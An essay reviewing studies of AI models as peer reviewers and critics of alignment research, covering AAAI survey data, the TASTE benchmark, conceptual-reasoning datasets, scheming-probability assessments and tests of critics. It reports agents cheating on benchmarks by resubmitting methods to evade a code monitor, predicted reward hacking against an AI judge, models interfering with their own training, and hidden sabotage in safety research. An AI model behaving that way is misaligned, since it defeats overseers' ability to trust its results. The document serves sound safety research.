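*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects further criticisms of the Harvard study. GPT-5.5 compared the reviews on areas that a model had generated, and King and Worthington didn't check these against areas chosen by people. The editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects, and few of the papers were qualitative. These are good reasons to doubt the exact percentages, but they don't explain the lower rate of false claims. Erz still thinks AI models are excellent at reviewing papers, and he uses them on his own drafts.

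Other comparisons are less one-sided. In *AI as a peer reviewer*, by Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts submitted to a cardiology journal. Without knowing which reviews came from AI, they rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. But Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok compared reviews of 119 articles from the medical journal *BMJ Open* and found that the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They concluded that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks critical judgement and awareness of context. Heng Li cites another 2026 study, by Lemberger and colleagues, in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness.

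Heng Li acknowledges that authors may prefer whichever review requires less work from them. The studies used different models, instructions and kinds of judge, so they don't support a single conclusion about whether AI reviews are better. King and Worthington generated only one review of each manuscript with each set of instructions, so their study can't show how much a second review by the same model would have differed.

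### Which flaws matter?

The AAAI conference also surveyed its authors and reviewers. In each of the 5,834 completed questionnaires, a respondent rated their agreement with statements about one review on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, respondents rated AI reviews better than human reviews on six of nine criteria. The largest advantages were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondents hadn't considered (0.61). They rated AI reviews worse on the other three, which were overemphasising minor issues, making technical errors, and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions.

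The respondents knew which reviews came from AI, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. Authors were more enthusiastic than committee members, possibly because the reviews were full of suggestions for revision, which are more useful for improving a paper than for deciding whether to accept it.

In their written comments, respondents complained most often that the AI reviews judged the big picture poorly, meaning a paper's novelty, significance and likely impact. They also complained about nitpicking and excessive length. Biswas and colleagues found the same pattern in their test with planted errors.

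The two studies asked about different things, so these complaints don't necessarily contradict Kim, Yoon and colleagues, whose scientists found the AI reviewers' correct criticisms more important than the human ones. A reviewer can find an important error in an experiment without knowing whether the experiment was worth doing. Kim, Yoon and colleagues also limited their AI reviewers to five points, which made them leave out their weaker ones.

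Developers can do something about nitpicking, though, because a longer list needn't contain more trivia. In a later test, Kim, Yoon and colleagues allowed a GPT-5.4 reviewer up to 15 points per paper. It made about seven, and an AI rater judged 95% of them correct, important and well supported. Two other review systems made about 11 and 19 points per paper, and only 58% to 60% of these met the same standard.

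It may be harder to teach AI reviewers what a field considers serious. Not knowing this was the most common weakness the scientists described, in 54 of 260 comments. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper because it didn't come with everything an outsider would need to reproduce the analysis. The criticism was accurate, and reasonable by the general standards of open science. But a physicist replied that the laboratory, CERN, keeps this material internally and doesn't expect authors to release it, so the objection was irrelevant by the field's standards.

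The scientists' ratings count ignorance of a field's norms as a weakness. This is usually right, but a field can have bad habits, such as testing lie detectors only on prompted lies. The ratings would penalise a critic from outside the field for correctly challenging such a habit, even though the objection would be valuable.

Experts often disagree about how important a criticism is. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct, but only 60% of the time on which of three levels of importance to give it. A developer could therefore use fairly consistent ratings to train a critic to give correct criticisms, but the critic would learn less from the much noisier ratings of importance.

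AI and human reviewers also disagreed about what was wrong with the parts of a paper they both criticised. Together, the three AI reviewers commented on the same part of the paper as 83% of the human criticisms, but repeated only 46% of those criticisms. A rater might therefore use an AI review to find passages that need attention, even without accepting its account of the problem.

### Noticing a flaw and acting on it

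AI reviewers can write sensible comments and still recommend rejecting far too few papers. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* compared human and AI recommendations on 300 manuscripts submitted to ophthalmology journals. Human reviewers recommended rejecting 73%, while ChatGPT and Gemini each recommended rejecting 2%. ChatGPT usually asked for major revisions and Gemini for minor ones. Human reviewers can be too harsh, but a reviewer that rejects almost nothing can't screen out weak papers.

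*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that AI reviewers often noted integrity problems in unsound papers but still scored them high enough for acceptance.

The effect of this gap depends on who makes the decision. Suppose an AI reviewer notices 80% of fatal flaws, treats half of those as serious, and recommends rejection for half of the ones it treats as serious. It rejects 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20% of fatally flawed papers because of the flaw. Noticing 95% of fatal flaws would raise this only to about 24%. Now suppose the reviewer still notices 80%, but a human rater reads its comments and makes the decision. If the rater recognises 90% of the reported flaws as fatal and always acts on them, the rater rejects 72% of the flawed papers. A reviewer that notices flaws well but judges them poorly is therefore much more useful for advising a human than for deciding which papers to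 accept or providing a reward signal.

The AAAI conference's AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and people made all the decisions. Among the committee members who answered the survey, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, but only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. So at least about a third of them credited the AI review with such a concern but did not agree that it changed their view.

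This could mean that the concerns were minor, that the reviewers had already decided to reject the paper for other reasons, or that people ignored good objections. The survey doesn't show which of these explanations apply, and it has no comparable figure for the effect of one more human review. Almost half of the committee members (49.4%) also said the AI review had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught.

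AI reviewers also differ widely in how harsh they are. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes a conference for papers written mainly by AI systems. Three AI reviewers with the same instructions scored each of the 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. The organisers had refined the instructions using human reviews from another conference. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30, Claude Sonnet 4's averaged 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's averaged 4.23. With a cut-off of 4, a paper with average scores would have passed only Gemini's review.

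A developer could correct for this by adjusting each reviewer's scores up or down, but the reviewers also ranked the papers differently. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.48, so one reviewer's scores accounted for only about 23% (0.48²) of the variation in another's.

Human experts reviewed the 79 papers with an average AI score of at least 4. On these papers, GPT-5's scores differed from the experts' by 0.91 points on average and Gemini's by 2.73. Because the organisers had selected papers with high AI scores, this comparison probably overstates how generous the AI reviewers were overall. It also can't show how many good papers the AI reviewers rejected, since no expert reviewed the rest.

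The reviews show that the AI reviewers' abilities were uneven. One noticed that a paper gave a statistic as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. In another paper, all three found that the abstract didn't match the content. But Gemini called one submission "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while a human expert suspected that the authors had either left experiments unfinished or reported only the favourable results. The expert's suspicion depended on noticing what was missing, rather than on the careful reading needed to spot a mismatched statistic.

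The organisers used a separate program to check references rather than relying on the AI reviewers. It searched the web for every cited work and flagged possible fabrications in 142 of the 253 papers. A paper's persuasiveness doesn't affect this kind of check, so it makes sense to run it before asking a critic to judge the paper.

None of this tests what would happen if authors wrote for the AI reviewer. Turner describes a proposal by King and Worthington that would encourage authors to do so. A journal would publish an official review prompt, and authors would submit the resulting AI review with their paper and a letter explaining any disagreements with the review. The editor could also get a second AI review using a private prompt and call in human reviewers for hard cases.

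Authors would revise their papers until the public reviewer returned few criticisms. Some revisions would improve the papers, but Baumann and colleagues found that low-effort rewriting can also raise AI scores without any new evidence. If the private prompt used the same model, the same rewriting might also raise the private reviewer's score.

Heng Li raises a problem with the number of comments AI reviewers make. In normal peer review, authors have to answer every comment, and he has seen an AI produce more than 30 on a single paper. The AAAI authors didn't have to answer the AI reviews point by point. Li found no study of how AI reviews affect normal review in a realistic setting, and King and Worthington didn't measure whether their AI reviews led to better papers.

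### Plans for research that nobody has done yet

A reviewer can check the results of a finished paper, but has to judge whether the method in a research plan will work, as with many alignment proposals. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues tested this kind of judgment in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, a Tokyo-led study of eight research projects. For each project, a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan, and ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote another from the same title, background and goal.

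Four senior physicists and two newer AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, scored the 32 plans without being told who had written them. They rated each plan out of five on clarity, choice of methods, resource planning, and feasibility. The physicists gave the human plans an average of 3.52 and the AI plans 3.51. Both AI reviewers scored the AI plans about one point higher than the human ones.

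This fits the preference for AI-written papers that other studies found, and the scoring rules could be one cause. A plan earned top marks if it had a clear sequence of steps, listed its tools precisely and addressed its risks. The AI reviewers cited similar features when explaining how they recognised AI-written plans: a uniform five-step structure, exhaustive lists of tools and a standard step for reducing risk. A reviewer that applied the rules literally would reward these features whether or not they suited the project. The physicists may have given less credit for standard phrases, and some noticed unrealistic timelines and irrelevant methods.

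The AI reviewers may also have recognised AI writing and favoured it. They correctly identified whether an AI or a human wrote each of the 32 plans, while the physicists were right 79% of the time about AI plans and 72% about human ones. Scoring the plans before guessing who wrote them made no significant difference to the ratings, but a reviewer could respond to a familiar style without being asked who wrote the plan.

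The physicists' scores are an imperfect measure of the plans' quality. The physicists often disagreed with one another, they weren't necessarily experts on each topic, and one page leaves out much of what makes a plan succeed or fail. The AI reviewers could have been right that the AI plans were better. Finding out would require carrying out the plans, which the study didn't do.

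## Can AI critics judge alignment proposals, where there is no answer key?

Anthropic's *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is the nearest thing to a direct test. It examined whether AI models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do.

They began with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that might have led to them. One question was what research would help when a model's defences score well on a benchmark but fail against new attacks in real use. Opus 4.6 then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four reviewers, who scored it independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

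The benchmark includes only clear preferences. In each of its 92 pairs of proposals, one researcher scored the two at least two points apart and was strongly confident about both scores. To estimate how well people do, Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from other researchers who hadn't discussed it with that person. These scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best of 19 models, chose that proposal 60% of the time, and the worst model chose it 41% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

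With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%. If all 19 models were guessing independently, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one reached 60%. Fable 5 is probably doing a little better than guessing, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. The human score is also uncertain, varying from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs the researchers kept when they removed repeats. It was 83% on the 50 pairs where one other person had scored both proposals. The true gap between Fable 5 and the researchers could be anywhere from a few points to about 30, and the test can't rank the other models.

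Part of the gap arises because models favored proposals that answered their question better. Both people and models were instructed not to focus on this, since all the proposals answered well enough. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it agreed on only about four of the 18 pairs that shared a question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models gained 17 points on those 18 pairs. Developers can probably fix a fault like this.

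Agreement with researchers is also a poor measure of whether a model is right. Nobody carried out the proposals, so nobody knows which ones would have worked. One researcher supplied the preferred answer for 38 of the 92 pairs. A model that noticed a problem the researchers had all missed would lose marks for it.

Choosing the better of two proposals is also a different task from finding a flaw in one. The better proposal may address a more important problem but contain the worse mistake, or both may fail. The objection to the lie-detector proposal, that researchers had prompted every lie, is equally serious whether the rival proposal is good or bad. A model could therefore do badly on TASTE and still be a useful critic, or do well on it and miss a serious flaw.

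### What discussion did for the researchers

Before any discussion, researchers in the field agreed with each other on only 53% of comparisons between proposals for the same question, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

Discussion alone didn't help. Afterwards, researchers agreed with those from the other discussion pair 49% of the time. Among preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after. The rise can't simply mean that two people talked each other into the same view, because the comparison was always with the other pair. But the 68% comes from 65 comparisons, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

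Transcripts of the discussions suggest why talking helped in only some cases. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 6%, both found the text confusing, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A critic can settle disagreements like these by pointing to a sentence in the proposal or an earlier paper. Another 23% came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, and 21% from different views about how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality. A critic can clarify the reasons for such a disagreement but can't point to anything that would settle it.

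For human adversarial review, this suggests that reviewers should argue about a proposal, then say how sure they are, and that the developer should disregard unsure verdicts. Only 18% of the comparisons after discussion involved strong confidence, so the developer would have no usable verdict on the other 82%. The TASTE discussions also weren't adversarial. The researchers compared reasons, but nobody had the job of attacking a proposal. Giving someone that job might have exposed more misreadings, or it might have just made people defend their first opinion.

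### Judging the objection instead of the proposal

People who disagree about a proposal may still agree about whether an objection to it is any good. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) is a test built on this idea. It contains short texts that defend a position in philosophy, decision theory, AI safety and other subjects, along with critiques of each text that experts have rated. The main ratings are centrality (how much the position depends on the point under attack), strength (how well the critique attacks that point) and correctness (whether the critique's own claims are true).

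One text claims to derive a moral conclusion from two purely factual premises. The first is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what she believes. A better critique objects to the second premise, since calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too. Three experts gave the first critique an overall rating of 0 to 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The experts gave the second critique 0.95 to 1. They didn't have to settle whether facts can ever imply moral conclusions to rate either critique.

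Experts have rated critiques of alignment work in public contests, but they can disagree widely. In a contest from December 2023, entrants criticised published alignment methods, and experts scored the critiques without knowing who wrote them. One critique discussed a method for training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. Two judges gave it 9 and 7 out of 10 for accuracy. A third gave it 4 and thought it far too pessimistic. A fourth gave it 2 overall, mostly because it didn't reach the objections this judge considered most important. A single score would not have shown that the third judge was objecting to the critique's correctness and the fourth mainly to which objections it raised.

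Cooper and colleagues reduce such disagreements by giving raters a detailed scoring guide and having them discuss large differences. A rater who has overlooked something can add a revised rating, and the original stays on record. Some subjectivity remains, especially in how raters divide a critique's merit between centrality and strength.

The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 texts. It makes up 60% of a wider measure that *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) uses to track how well models reason about questions that no experiment can practically settle. Epoch AI explains that a model's score on the critiques is the correlation between its ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100, and that even an ideal judge would score only about 85 because the experts' ratings are noisy. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored highest on the whole index,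 with 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of about 91.

Opus 5 scored near chance on TASTE, which fits the idea that objections are easier to judge than proposals, though TASTE is too small to establish this. The critiques may also be easier to judge because they vary enormously in quality, whereas all the TASTE proposals had survived several rounds of selection. One researcher rated nearly every critique, so a high score on the critiques largely reflects agreement with that person.

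Weaker models can be very bad at judging critiques. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters gave a score of 0.9 or higher to 29% of the model-written critiques that an expert considered almost worthless, but to only 10% of equally poor critiques by people. Fluent writing may have misled the model, but the gap may also reflect how the dataset was built, because its builders had looked for model-written critiques that AI judges overrate. Training the model on the expert's ratings brought both figures to zero. The next step would be to train other models to write critiques that this judge scores highly, and the post predicts that reward hacking will then be a major problem.

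### Ten papers and one assumption

Even if a critic judged every proposal well, a developer would still face the harder task of combining many results into one verdict before releasing a new model. Bowkis and colleagues call this verdict an overall safety assessment. It is an estimate of the probability that the new model is not scheming, that is, not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

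They argue that debate is poorly suited to this. Debate splits a claim into steps that together imply it, as in the prime-counting example, so a false claim has at least one false step for a critic to point to. A safety assessment instead combines results that each shift a probability. Even if every result is correct, the assessment can be far too confident because the results depend on each other in ways the assessor didn't allow for.

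Their example is a set of ten papers, each giving evidence that a new model isn't scheming. If the papers are treated as independent evidence, scheming seems very unlikely. But all ten may assume the same theory of how AI systems behave.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that, before anyone reads the papers, there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming. Each paper reports a test that an honest model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. The new model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, a scheming model would manage this once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tries, so

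chance of scheming = (0.2 × 1/1,024) / (0.2 × 1/1,024 + 0.8) ≈ 0.024%

Now suppose that all ten tests depend on one assumption. The assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and if it is false, a scheming model passes every test. A scheming model then passes all ten with probability 0.1 + 0.9/1,024, or about 10%. This makes the chance that the model is scheming about 2.5%, a hundred times higher than if the tests were independent.

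| Tests passed | Chance of scheming if the tests are independent | Chance of scheming with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.024% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

Ten more papers of the same kind make the assessor far more confident but leave the real risk almost unchanged, much as extra critics add little when they share a blind spot. Reviewing the papers one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because the doubtful assumption raises a scheming model's chance of passing a single test only from 50% to 55%. A critic of any one paper would rightly call that a small weakness.

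Real evidence would be messier. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of results can depend on each other even when no two of them do. For example, if the three results are two coin tosses and whether they match, any two are unrelated, but together they determine the third. The dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't do so fails at once.

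There is no easy way around this problem. A developer could have an AI choose a few key papers, which would simplify the connections, but would then have to trust the AI's choice. A critic could estimate the probability that each paper is wrong, but ten separate probabilities don't determine how often the papers are wrong together. Assuming they are always wrong together would be safe, but then ten papers would provide no more evidence than one.

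Some of the parts would also be hard to judge, such as how much can be learned about the new model from an experiment on a small one. Splitting up the assessment still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research.

### Could a critic find the assumption?

There is a good case that an AI critic could find an assumption shared by all ten papers. It can read them together and list the assumptions each paper's conclusion depends on. An assumption that appears on all ten lists is easy to see, even if each paper gives it only half a sentence. Human reviewers rarely do this because they usually receive one paper at a time. The judge can check the result by reading ten short passages.

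The critic would only have to show that the assumption is doubtful, not that it is false. In the example, a 10% chance that the ten papers' shared assumption is false raises the estimated risk from about one in 4,100 to one in 41. The critic could also recommend a better experiment. If the model passed one more test of the same strength that didn't depend on the assumption, the risk would halve to about one in 80, a bigger reduction than ten more papers like the first ten would give.

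The main difficulty is that the assumption may be unstated. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had 11 AI systems review them. The best one caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something a careful reader would expect. In one paper, the deleted text included a statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. An assumption that a whole field takes for granted is a similar omission, except that no earlier version of the text contains it.

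A critic that does look for unstated assumptions will find more than a judge can check, most of them harmless. All ten papers also assume, for example, that the software recorded the answers correctly and that the model under test is the one the developer will release. Picking out the few assumptions that matter takes the kind of judgement the TASTE researchers disagreed on. The critic may also share the proposal's assumptions, having learned from the same papers.

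The team setting up Alignment journal, a new journal for the field, thinks current models are better at finding small, checkable mistakes than at judging the big picture, which fits the results of the AAAI trial. The field also has few settled conventions about method, so a critic can't simply compare a proposal with accepted practice. The team plans to show reviewers an AI report only after they have submitted their own, so that the AI report doesn't anchor their judgment.

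Giving a critic all the evidence and asking it to look for shared assumptions would therefore probably help. People would still have to decide how likely each assumption is to be false, and the final estimate can depend almost entirely on that number. If that chance were 1% instead of 10% in the example, the risk would be about one in 370.

### When a benchmark can decide

Critics matter less when developers can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten alignment failures that public benchmarks cover, including deception, unsupported claims and agreeing with users who are wrong. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train a small model. They tried each method for about half an hour, aiming to raise the score on three to five benchmarks. A method failed if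 it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven of these failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking about six hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because people couldn't see their results and revise, and because the agents' score is the highest of about 150 noisy ones. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that AI can supply many promising methods for people to refine. Giving new agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

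In this set-up, a hidden benchmark determines the score, so a persuasive write-up doesn't help and a critic has much less to check. The agents still needed monitoring, so one model read their code to block forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the benchmark's own data. A later check found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance.

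People also had to choose the benchmarks, which required the difficult judgement. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over to others. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that agents have nothing to improve against when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. A critic could help there by asking whether a model that scores well on a deception benchmark might still tell lies the benchmark doesn't try to provoke.

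### Testing a critic without an answer key

To test an AI critic on alignment proposals, researchers need examples with known flaws. They can get these in several ways, but each leaves out some important flaws.

The simplest test is to plant flaws in sound work and count exactly how many a critic catches, but the flaws have to be hard enough to find. Litvak's first set was so obvious that the models found them at once, so he turned to deleting text. He didn't measure false alarms. The system that caught 71 planted errors made 512 comments, and because the original papers also had problems, nobody knows how many of the other comments were right. Planting flaws also can't test whether a critic would catch a kind of mistake that nobody has thought of.

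Another option is to collect flawed reasoning that experts have already checked. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) does this for subjects including medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Its datasets record whether a long solution is flawed and, in most cases, what the flaw is. Recording the flaw matters because a critic can reject a bad solution for the wrong reason. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error.

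The hardest cases were arguments that were right about whether a program worked but wrong about why. The best model identified the problem in 40% of them, compared with a human baseline of 26%. Alignment proposals can easily have this kind of flaw. A method may work on today's models for reasons other than the stated ones, and readers rely on the stated reasons when they expect it to work on the next model. But the questions in these datasets have known answers, so a critic that can solve the problem can work backwards from its own answer to find the mistake. It can't do that with a proposal about a model that doesn't exist yet. People and models also inserted many of the flaws on purpose, and Recchia and colleagues warn that a model trained to deceive might make different ones.

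Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing critics on research projects whose results appeared after the model's training data ends. A critic could read the original plan, predict where it would run into trouble, and be scored on what happened. This comes closest to judging a real proposal, because the flaws weren't invented for the test and the critic can't have read about the outcome. However, the outcome shows only whether the experiment worked. It doesn't show whether broader claims in the plan are true, such as a claim that the method would keep a much more capable model honest. A plan can also fail because of bad luck or poor execution, so a critic that correctly judged it to be sound may lose marks.

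Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having non-experts judge work that experts find easy. The experts' verdicts serve as the answers, and researchers measure how much a critic helps the non-experts reach them. Researchers could use this method today to test critics with human judges on safety arguments. But it counts the experts' shared mistakes as correct answers, and TASTE suggests that experts would not agree on a verdict for many proposals. Non-experts also know that experts understand the subject better. When a model's work goes beyond what any expert understands, nobody can supply the verdict.

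Bowkis and colleagues also propose a red-team exercise on a whole body of research. One team has an AI hide errors in a collection of papers, another team tries to find them with AI help, and the organisers record which kinds of error survive which kinds of review. In a related exercise, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*) found that reviewers with AI help did little better than chance at recognising deliberately flawed safety research. Such exercises test review against an opponent, which the other methods mostly don't. But deliberate errors may differ from those that training on approval produces, and reviewers who know that someone may have hidden an error probably look harder than usual. The red team also can't hide an assumption it hasn't noticed.

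Part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index tests whether a model's judgements are consistent, which requires no answer key. For example, a model shouldn't assign a higher probability to two claims both being true than to the first being true. A critic that fails such checks when discussing a safety assessment is unreliable on that subject, but one that passes may still be consistently wrong.

None of these methods directly tests whether a critic can combine evidence that shares a hidden assumption. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing this by having AI agents forecast groups of related events. If ten forecasts all depend on the same economic trend, an agent that understands the connection should expect many of them to fail together, and the outcomes will show whether it gave that enough weight. Such events happen constantly, so researchers could run this test many times. But it would show whether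 an agent can handle connections in a subject with a long record of past outcomes, which safety assessments of new models don't have.
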